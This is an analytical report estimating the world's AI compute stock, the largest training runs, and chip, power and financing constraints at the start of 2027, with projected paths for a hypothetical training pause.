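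The database has no sales figures for Nvidia before 2022, for Google before late 2022, or for other chipmakers before 2024. The missing chips are few and slow compared with those sold since, so they barely affect the total.

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's chips made up only about 3% of world sales in late 2025, so even a large error in its figures would hardly change an estimate of the world's stock. The same error would matter much more to an estimate of what China could train on its own, for instance if a pause covered only the United States.

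Most of the error in the world total therefore comes from timing. A range of 30 to 50 million H100e covers any delay from zero to two quarters, or a 25% error in sales if the delay is one quarter. It doesn't cover errors in both delay and sales that push the total in the same direction.

### The largest run with a published estimate

Grok 4, from July 2025, still has the largest published training compute figure, at 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI says its data on closed-weight models is limited after early 2025. There seems to be no published FLOP estimate for any closed-weight frontier model of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

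One of those models very probably took more compute to train than Grok 4. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, it would reach about 5.6×10^27 FLOP by January 2027, eleven times the compute used to train Grok 4. But that figure assumes the trend continues through the period in which the data run out. A separate estimate comes from the hardware that developers had.

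### Bounding an unknown run

A training run can't use more chips than its developer has, and large runs are easiest at a single site with fast connections between chips. Satellite images, permits and company announcements often reveal a site's size, so multiplying the site's computing capacity by a plausible run length gives a rough upper bound on the run's compute.

Suppose a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 trained during the first half of the year. The largest site OpenAI could use throughout that time was Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which had about 370,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI.

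| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The whole site | 370,000 H100e |
| Peak speed | 370,000 × 2×10^15 FLOP per second | 7.4×10^20 FLOP per second |
| Real speed | 30% of the peak | 2.2×10^20 FLOP per second |
| Length | 100 days × 86,400 seconds | 8.64×10^6 seconds |
| Size of the run | Real speed × length | 1.9×10^27 FLOP |

Grok 4 provides a test of the same steps. xAI's Colossus 1 data center had about 200,000 H100e from February 2025. A 100-day run on all of it at 30% of peak speed would use 1.0×10^27 FLOP, twice the published estimate. xAI may have used only part of the site, trained for fewer than 100 days or run the chips below 30% of peak speed. If OpenAI also used only half of what its site allowed, its run used about 1×10^27 FLOP.

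A run could also be bigger than the table suggests. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which OpenAI also uses, had about 450,000 H100e by mid-April 2026. If OpenAI had combined both of its sites for 100 days, the run would have reached 4.3×10^27 FLOP. Training across distant sites is harder, but some of the work doesn't need fast links. In reinforcement learning, for example, models can produce their attempts at one site while chips at another update the model. Anthropic had about 690,000 H100e at a single site in Indiana from late March, enough for 3.6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

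William Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months, is in a similar range. He didn't give a total in FLOP, which depends on the type of chip. At 30% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would do 6×10^26 to 9×10^26 FLOP in that time, and the same number of Blackwell chips would do 1.6×10^27 to 2.4×10^27. Since he said "more than" 100,000 chips, these totals are closer to minimums.

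A reasonable middle estimate for the largest run before January 2027 is 2×10^27 FLOP, four times Grok 4. The range runs from 5×10^26, if no 2026 model was larger than Grok 4, to 6×10^27, roughly the size if the old trend had continued. Only the developers can narrow this range. A government that imposed a training pause could ask them, and probably should before it does anything else.

### Where the rest of a developer's compute goes

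The bound assumes that a developer uses a whole site for one run, but experiments (smaller runs that test ideas) and serving customers also require chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Research had a larger share in 2024, when most of OpenAI's compute went to uses, mainly experiments, other than serving customers and final training runs, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

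These shares cover a whole year, but the formula needs the share of chips in use during the run, and the two can differ a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of it did research, a 100-day run on 370,000 H100e would use 43% of the research chips while it lasted, but only about 12% of the year's research compute, because 100 days is a little over a quarter of a year.

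The split sets the starting share, a₀, and therefore how much the largest run can grow without new chips. OpenAI has 1.74 million H100e and used 370,000 for its last run, so it could make its next run 4.7 times as large by using its whole fleet, or 2.4 times as large if it kept half the fleet for serving customers.

By January 2027, developers may have room for much larger runs. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold during the year, which would take OpenAI to about 7 million H100e. A run on 370,000 H100e would then use about a twentieth of its fleet. Developers may have kept runs that small because experiments and serving customers were better uses of the chips. But OpenAI may also have trained something much bigger in the second half of 2026, so the upper part of the range for the largest run is worth taking seriously.

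### Reference starting values

All later calculations use the following values for January 1, 2027. They replace the 20 million H100e in the earlier examples, which was the total sold as of a year earlier.

| Quantity | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock (S₀) | 40 million H100e | 30 to 50 million |
| Additions over the past year | 24 million H100e | 20 to 30 million |
| Largest run so far | 2×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 to 6×10^27 |
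| Share of the stock in that run (a₀) | 1% | 0.25% to 3% |

The additions are the 24 million chips that went into service during 2026, the difference between the 40 million at the end of the year and the 16 million at its start. Sales rose throughout the year, and the latest quarter's 9 million is equivalent to 36 million a year. A case in which chip orders stop growing on the first day of the pause should use 36 million a year, because 24 million would mean that orders had fallen by a third.

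At 30% of peak speed, a 100-day run of 2×10^27 FLOP needs about 390,000 H100e, which is 1% of 40 million. This share is calculated from the size of the largest run, so changing the run's size also changes the share.

Uncertainty about the largest run affects the overhang ratio far more than uncertainty about the stock. Every physical ratio calculated from 2×10^27 FLOP is four times too small if the largest run was Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, and three times too large if it was 6×10^27.

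## Project chip production and price-performance

The pause starts with 40 million H100e in service. Every later year follows from one line of bookkeeping:

Stock next year = stock this year − retirements + additions

Additions depend on how much buyers spend, how much computing speed a dollar buys, and how much the factories can make.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same rule and extends it to effective compute. In words, its equation reads:

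Change in effective compute = stock × growth in software efficiency − retirements + spending on new chips × hardware efficiency × software efficiency

Hardware efficiency is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and software efficiency is the useful work that developers get from each FLOP. Software efficiency appears in the first term, multiplied by the entire stock, because a better algorithm runs on old chips as well as new ones. Hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, because a chip bought in 2025 doesn't get faster when Nvidia releases a better one in 2027.

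Suppose 40 million H100e are running and buyers are about to add 60 million. If the new chips turn out 30% faster than expected, the stock after a year is 118 million H100e instead of 100 million, an 18% gain. If algorithms turn out 30% better than expected, the effective stock is 30% larger, because better algorithms apply to every chip in service. The formula for the overhang ratio keeps algorithms in a separate term, A, because they raise effective compute even when nobody adds chips, whereas faster designs help only through new chips.

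*GATE* also predicts how much people will invest, but those predictions deserve less trust. Epoch AI itself has described the model's conclusion that the world should ideally invest $25 trillion in AI right away as "dubious," though the bookkeeping doesn't depend on it.

### Why the stock grew faster than the additions

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But quarterly additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over five years, the stock would grow 391-fold at the first rate and 98-fold at the second.

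Most of the difference comes from the dates. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market just after ChatGPT. By 2024, factories were producing far more compute than the existing stock contained, so the stock kept growing quickly even after the growth of additions had slowed. Its growth has been slowing since. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Under the reference values, the stock grows 2.5-fold during 2026. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate.

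Sales missing from the early years of the database also make the chip stock appear to grow faster than it did. Chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in the first quarter of 2024, when they make up one-fourth of that quarter's 925,000 H100e. Their earlier chips are missing from the starting stock.

The 2.5 figure is therefore the better one to project, though it could still be too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Tom's Hardware has since put Rubin's revenue at $20 billion. If additions grew 2.25-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the stock would reach 62 times its starting size after five years instead of 98.

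### More money, more chips, better chips

Growth of 2.5-fold a year can come from buyers spending more or from each dollar buying more computing speed. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing speed each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That implies spending growth of about 68% a year, because 1.68 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5.

The same growth is also the product of growth in the number of chips and growth in the speed of each chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the speed of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The number of chips must therefore have grown about 1.56-fold a year to give the 2.5-fold total. Spending grew slightly faster than the number of chips because each new generation costs more per chip.

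These averages hide big swings from year to year, as totals from Epoch AI's quarterly figures show.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in speed per dollar | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024, buyers spent three times as much on chips as in 2023, but the chips were only slightly better. In 2025, spending growth fell by half, but the switch from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its better Blackwell chips made up for most of the slowdown. In 2026, spending seems to be the main source of growth again. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 2.1-fold in the year to October. If spending across the whole market rose as much, better chips contributed only about a 1.2-fold increase to the 2.5-fold growth in compute.

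According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total compute grew more than the number of chips, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the average chip was about 20% faster.

Misjudging the mix of chip generations can cause a similar error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI revised its view of how quickly Google had switched to newer TPUs. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5%, but the estimated compute rose by 36%.

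Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times the level a year earlier, and that the company expects $21.7 billion in the next quarter. If that revenue doubled in 2027 and each dollar bought 30% to 49% more compute, Broadcom's customers would get 2.6 to 3 times as much compute. The forecast that revenue will double comes from a seller and assumes no pause, and some of the revenue is for networking equipment.

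### Which of these a pause would change

A pause would probably reduce spending on chips before it slowed their improvement, because buyers can cancel an order in a week, whereas chip designers spend years on each generation. Rubin is already on sale, so customers in the first year or two would get better chips even if research budgets fell. Improvements in later generations are less certain. In *GATE*, hardware efficiency grows faster when companies spend more on hardware research, and a chip designer that had lost a third of its sales would presumably spend less on it.

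The long-run trend is also slower than 49% a year. Epoch AI finds that speed per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, while the 49% figure covers only three years and includes the jump to Blackwell. Part of the older trend came from using less precise numbers, and designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further reductions. About 30% a year is a sensible figure for a multi-year pause. The range is much wider for a one-year pause, since the gain was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as Blackwell took over.

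Chip prices could change faster than chip technology. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to make, while its effective price in Nvidia's server systems is $33,000 to $42,000. If demand fell and Nvidia halved its prices, each dollar would immediately buy twice the computing speed, so the number of new chips would fall by a smaller percentage than spending.

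Energy efficiency has improved about as fast as cost-effectiveness. Epoch AI says leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year and that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. Those figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 2.7 years is growth of only 29% a year. The lower rate looks closer, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which came out four years earlier, and that works out at 32% a year. Because efficiency and cost-effectiveness have improved at similar rates, a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it did before, so a pause that kept spending flat would also keep the yearly demand for new power roughly flat.

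### What limits the factories

Nearly every advanced AI chip outside China comes from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC makes the processor, then joins it to high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside it. This last step is called advanced packaging.

According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory, rather than the supply of processors, limited chip production in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and Epoch AI puts their sales of it at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

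Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI show rapid but slowing growth in TSMC's packaging capacity. The wafers in the table are the silicon discs on which TSMC assembles the chips.

| End of | Packaging capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

If packaging capacity rose evenly through each year, its 2026 average was about 1.58 times its 2025 average, very close to the 1.56-fold growth in the number of chips. The match is partly coincidence, since newer chips are larger and fewer fit on a wafer, but it suggests that packaging allowed little more than the recent pace of growth.

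To keep up that pace in 2027, TSMC would need an average capacity of about 133,000 wafers a month. It would have to end the year at about 166,000, adding more than twice as much capacity as it did in 2026. If it added the same 30,000 as in 2026, average capacity would rise only 1.35-fold, and with each chip 1.6 times as fast, the compute added per year would grow about 2.2-fold.

Processor production becomes a constraint later. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario AI 2027, estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027. AI companies have been able to grow by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to phones and computers. If AI chips take 40% in 2027, their number keeps growing 1.56-fold a year, and capacity grows 15% a year, they will need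 all of that capacity by 2030. Dean therefore expected growth in chip production to fall from about 1.65-fold a year to 1.25-fold after 2027.

Making more processors would require more EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Epoch AI estimates a wait of 12 to 18 months for such equipment, about two years for a major upgrade of an existing chip factory, and four to five years for a new one. *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years for a new factory, but that covers only the time from the start of construction to the start of production, not permits and planning.

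Because of these delays, a pause would affect chip supply very differently at one, three and five years. A one-year pause can't change how many machines are in the factories, because manufacturers ordered them before it began. In a longer pause, machines ordered in the first year could be running by the third. If a company decided on the first day not to build a factory, that factory would have opened four or five years later, so the lost supply wouldn't show until after a three-year pause had ended.

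Past investment also continues to add capacity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a good part of the roughly $600 billion big tech companies were investing in a year was setup for later years. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

Manufacturers can't easily make up lost time after a pause. In *GATE*, the cost of expanding the stock rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, to reflect shortages of machines and materials. If a pause cuts the number of new factories, the first training runs afterward will have to rely on chips that already exist.

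### How long chips stay in service

Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. *GATE* assumes that the chip stock loses 30% of its value each year, citing Ostrouchov et al. (2020), but that rate includes obsolescence as well as breakdowns. Obsolescence would matter much less if a pause stopped sales of training-capable chips, because no better chips would arrive to replace the old ones and owners would have good reason to keep them running.

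The same caution applies to how long chips stay useful for frontier training. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Developers stopped using those chips because faster ones were available. After a pause, an old chip would compete only with chips that factories had made during the pause.

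The simplest assumption is that chips fail at the same rate whatever their age. With an average life of five years, about 18% of the stock would then retire each year. But the fleet is unusually young. More than half of it arrived during 2026, and only about 5 million H100e arrived before 2025, so if chips instead last a fixed number of years, few would retire at first and many would later retire at about the same time.

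| How chips retire | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate, five-year average life | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| Steady rate of 30% a year, as in *GATE* | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| Every chip lasts exactly five years | 99% | 87% | 0% |
| Every chip lasts exactly six years | 100% | 96% | 60% |

Nobody expects every chip to fail at exactly five years, but survival in the fifth year is very uncertain. In the last two rows, one extra year of life changes the answer from zero to 60%. For a three-year pause, the steady retirement rate based on a five-year life probably retires too many chips, because most of the fleet would still be less than four years old.

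### The three main paths

The first path assumes that additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, from 24 million H100e in 2026 to 60, 150, 375, 938 and 2,344 million over the next five years. Without retirements, the stock grows from 40 million to 100 million after one year, 625 million after three and 3.9 billion after five, or 2.5, 16 and 98 times its starting size. The stock also grows 2.5-fold a year because the 2026 additions are 60% of the starting stock, the share that steady growth at that rate requires.

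The second path assumes that additions stop growing when the pause begins and stay at their latest pace of 36 million H100e a year. If no chips are retired, the stock grows from 40 million H100e to 76 million after one year, 148 million after three and 220 million after five, or 1.9, 3.7 and 5.5 times its starting size.

On the third path, nobody adds training-capable chips, so the stock only shrinks. With a five-year average life, 82% of the original stock is left after one year, 55% after three and 37% after five.

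Retirements reduce the stock much more on the flat path than on the growing path. On the flat path, the stock is 40 × 0.82 + 36 = 69 million H100e after the first year and 69 × 0.82 + 36 = 92 million after the second. It reaches 140 million after the fifth year, compared with 220 million without retirements. It would eventually level off near 200 million, when the 18% retired each year equals the 36 million added. On the growing path, retirements reduce the stock by only about a tenth, because most of the chips are always new.

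The table includes retirements and adds two paths that lie between steady growth and no growth.

| Path | Stock after 1 year (million H100e) | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 93 (2.3×) | 560 (14×) | 3,490 (87×) |
| Additions grow 2.5-fold in the first year, then 1.69-fold | 93 (2.3×) | 317 (7.9×) | 939 (23×) |
| Spending stays flat and a dollar buys 30% more each year | 69 (1.7×) | 145 (3.6×) | 265 (6.6×) |
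| Additions stay flat | 69 (1.7×) | 112 (2.8×) | 140 (3.5×) |
| No new training-capable chips | 33 (0.82×) | 22 (0.55×) | 15 (0.37×) |

The second row uses Dean's figures for the years after 2027, when he expects processor supply to limit growth. He projects that the number of chips will grow 1.25-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold, for combined growth of 1.69-fold a year. This path still assumes that demand continues through the pause, but it lowers the five-year result almost fourfold.

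Five years of the growth in the top row seems implausible. Buyers would need to spend 13 to 24 times as much on chips in the fifth year as in 2026, depending on whether a dollar buys 49% or 32% more computing power each year. Packaging capacity would have to reach roughly 800,000 wafers a month, eight times its level at the end of 2026, and construction of new chip factories would have to be under way almost from the first day. One year of such growth poses none of these problems, and three years might be possible if manufacturers have already ordered enough machines.

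Assuming flat additions is more pessimistic than it sounds, because it implies a steep and continuing fall in demand. If a dollar buys 30% more computing speed every year, buyers would have to cut spending by nearly a quarter each year to keep additions flat. If they instead held spending constant, the stock would follow the third row and after five years would be nearly twice as large as with flat additions.

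The bottom row excludes the 11 million H100e sold in late 2026 but not yet installed when the pause begins. If the rule let owners switch them on, they would raise the stock to about 42 million after one year, slightly more than at the start. It would then fall to 28 million after three years and 19 million after five, or 0.7 and 0.47 times the starting stock. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a processor about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold and starts packaging it about eight weeks before. At late-2026 sales rates, factories would hold another 7 to 8 million H100e of unfinished chips at these stages. A ban on training-capable chips should specify what happens to both groups, because together they amount to almost half of the starting stock.

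### How AI 2027's forecast is doing

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027, ten times the stock in March 2025. Much like the paths above, his forecast combines 1.35-fold annual growth in chip efficiency with 1.65-fold annual growth in chip production, which is limited by packaging and memory. The forecast is a useful test because it predates most of the current data.

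| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | In service, from Epoch AI's data | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 40 | 51 |
| 2027 | 100 | 100 if additions keep growing 2.5-fold | 128 on the same assumption |

Dean's projection has been very accurate so far. The stock in service at the end of 2026 matches his number almost exactly, and his figure for the year's additions, 25 million H100e, is close to the estimated 24 million. If he meant all chips sold, the actual total is about a quarter ahead of his projection.

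Dean's forecast for 2026 was accurate partly because two errors canceled out. He thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply roughly 5 to 7 million. He also expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it tripled. The match for 2026 is therefore weaker evidence for his growth rates than for the general method of multiplying chip improvement by growth in the number of chips.

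The last step in his forecast, from 40 million to 100 million H100e, requires adding 60 million in 2027, the same as in the first year of the fastest path. If a pause began in January 2027 and held additions flat, the stock would be about 69 million that December, almost a third below the forecast.

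## Check whether the new chips can be housed, powered and paid for

The projections of the chip stock assume that every new chip can be housed, powered and paid for. On the fastest path, where additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows from 40 million H100e to 3.5 billion in five years. We can judge how much of that growth is believable by converting it into gigawatts (GW) and dollars. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

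### From H100e to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity and "IT power" of the largest AI data centers. IT power is the most that the chips, servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Dividing a site's IT power by its computing capacity gives the IT power per H100e.

| Site | IT power | Compute | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1.475 million H100e | 0.84 kW |
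| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 0.818 million | 1.27 kW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1.019 million | 0.81 kW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 0.770 million | 0.88 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft, for OpenAI) | 636 MW | 0.769 million | 0.83 kW |

New Carlisle is an outlier because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, which do less computation per watt. About 0.85 kW is typical for the others.

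Cooling and power conversion add to this. To estimate total power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW in total, a ratio of 1.3. An H100e installed in 2026 therefore needs about 0.85 × 1.3 = 1.1 kW. A real H100 needs about 1.7 kW, according to a 2024 Epoch AI study of how far AI training could scale by 2030.

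The 24 million H100e that went into service during 2026 need about 26 GW at that rate. If the 16 million older ones average 1.35 kW each, a guess between the two figures, they need another 22 GW, for a total of 48 GW. The database gives a similar total. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute. If that is still about right, the 20.4 GW at the tracked sites implies 46 GW worldwide.

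These figures are capacities. Sites typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

The gain of roughly 30% a year in computation per watt lowers this need for later chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a similar 34% for whole systems. At 30% a year, an H100e added in 2027 needs 0.85 kW, one added in 2029 needs 0.50 kW and one added in 2031 needs 0.30 kW. The bookkeeping is then the same as for the chips themselves:

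Power next year = power this year − power of retired chips + additions × power per new H100e

With 18% of chips retiring each year, the fastest path needs 48 × 0.82 + 60 × 0.85 ≈ 90 GW after one year. The table shows the results of the formula for the growing and flat paths.

| Path | Power after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 90 GW | 330 GW | 1,200 GW |
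| Additions grow 2.5-fold in the first year, then 1.69-fold | 90 GW | 200 GW | 370 GW |
| Spending stays flat and a dollar buys 30% more each year | 70 GW | 100 GW | 125 GW |
| Additions stay flat | 70 GW | 85 GW | 80 GW |

The fastest path would need about as much power capacity by its fifth year as all the power plants in the United States have today. If the data centers drew 70% of it on average, they would use 1.8 times the electricity that the country generated in 2023. Even if efficiency improved faster, at 40% a year, the path would still need almost 900 GW.

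Forecasts for the next few years are much lower. Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026) reports a projection by Bloom Energy, a maker of fuel cells for on-site power, that American data centers of all kinds will grow from 80 GW in 2025 to about 150 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's 2024 study put non-AI data centers at about 37 GW, growing 8% a year. At that rate, they would use 50 GW by 2028, leaving 100 GW for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in its dataset. If the same share applies to power, the world would have about 133 GW for AI at the end of 2028. The fastest path stays within the forecast in the first year but exceeds it in the second, needing about 170 GW by the end of 2028.

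### How fast the largest sites have grown

A large training run is easiest at a single site, so the computing capacity of the largest site matters as well as the world total. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had about 18 times that by late November 2026.

Epoch AI also finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Compute has grown faster than power because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. Both trends rest on few data points. The power trend uses six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record, and its 90% interval for yearly growth is 1.9- to 2.7-fold.

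Construction has already begun on the sites that should set the next records for power and compute. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, roughly in line with the trend. It expects Google's Goodnight site to have 2 million H100e in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids to have 3.5 million a month later and Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in May 2028.

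The three sites due to set power records in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fits a separate line to the planned sites, growth slows from 2.3-fold a year to 1.5-fold. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because it may have missed some sites and construction dates can move. Compute should fall behind its own trend before 2028, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It should return to the trend around the start of 2028, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion are due.

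On the fastest path, Hyperion would hold about 4% of the world's stock, about the same share as Colossus 2 holds now. The largest site should therefore grow by about the same proportion as the stock over 2027 as a whole.

### Why bigger sites take longer

The wait for more compute depends on what a developer has to build to get it. Epoch AI estimates the steps as follows.

| What the developer needs | Rough investment | Wait |
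|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips, in an existing building | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |

As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. It projects that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030 if past growth continued, but around 2035 with these longer waits.

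Some data centers are built quickly. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale site can take two years or less, partly because a large campus opens in stages, with chips running in the first building while crews work on the next. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between completing a building's roof and switching on its first chips, to allow for wiring, racks and networking.

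Recent projects have also moved faster than expected. In the analysis that produced the table, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to reach 1.7 GW at the start of 2028. A rule that adds a year per tenfold increase is probably too pessimistic while companies are this eager to build, but no company would be as eager in the third year of a pause.

### The grid

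Power is harder to speed up than construction, because a data center's owner usually doesn't control the supply. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI counted only 27 American power plants larger than 2.5 GW. Their owners have probably sold much of the output under long contracts, and the most recent plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. A company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could add a lot of power, but it would need to plan three to five years ahead.

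Other grid users can contest a deal to power a data center from an existing plant. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its data center in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

Demand is also concentrating in a few places. Northern Virginia, the largest data-center hub in the United States, had about 5 GW of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expected it to reach about 10 GW by 2030. Bloom Energy expects Texas to have more than 40 GW by 2028, nearly 30% of the national total. One state's rules on connecting large users could therefore delay a noticeable part of the world's AI compute.

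In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned power. Adding up announced projects would therefore overstate the power in use about fourfold. Epoch AI's list of planned sites is safer because it includes only projects where construction has begun and completion looks likely.

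Data-center delays are already visible in company accounts. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-center capacity. Microsoft had the money and the customers to use that capacity.

### Who pays

One gigawatt powers 0.9 million H100e, which cost about $15.5 billion at the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100e. The building costs roughly another $10 billion per GW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and networking equipment would add more. The cost per gigawatt should stay about the same over time, because computing speed per dollar and per watt have improved at similar rates.

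On the fastest path, buyers would spend about $1.2 trillion in the first year, $4.5 trillion in the third and $17 trillion in the fifth. The fifth-year figure is about half of US annual economic output. The first-year figure is in line with current plans. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the industry expects the largest technology companies to invest about $1.3 trillion in 2027, though not all of it will go to AI.

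Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Since 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, after which the companies could no longer pay for all of it out of cash flow.

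Spending overtook cash generation on schedule. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that the same five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion. They had already cut share buybacks by 83%, so further cuts would save little. In the third quarter alone, Amazon spent $75.9 billion, generated $42.4 billion of operating cash and raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

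The gap will probably widen. If the five companies' cash flow keeps growing 23% a year, it will reach about $900 billion in 2027, which is $400 billion short of the expected $1.3 trillion. According to FactSet (2026), the companies are turning to debt, new shares and large leases. 王 reports that the credit-rating agency S&P Global expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative combined free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

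The five companies could have a shortfall without running out of money. All of them are profitable, and cloud revenue in the third quarter grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That seems right for 2027, but the third year of the fastest path would need more than three times as much money as the first, and lenders would have to provide most of it.

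### How two forecasts to 2030 have held up

Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. It considered single campuses of 1 to 5 GW feasible and estimated that the best-supplied company could gather about 8 GW across several sites, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

The study's estimate of total power was much too low. It projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. If the United States has three-quarters of today's 48 GW, it has 36 GW and reached the 2030 figure about four years early. The study assumed that total data-center capacity would grow about 15% a year, which utilities' plans at the time supported.

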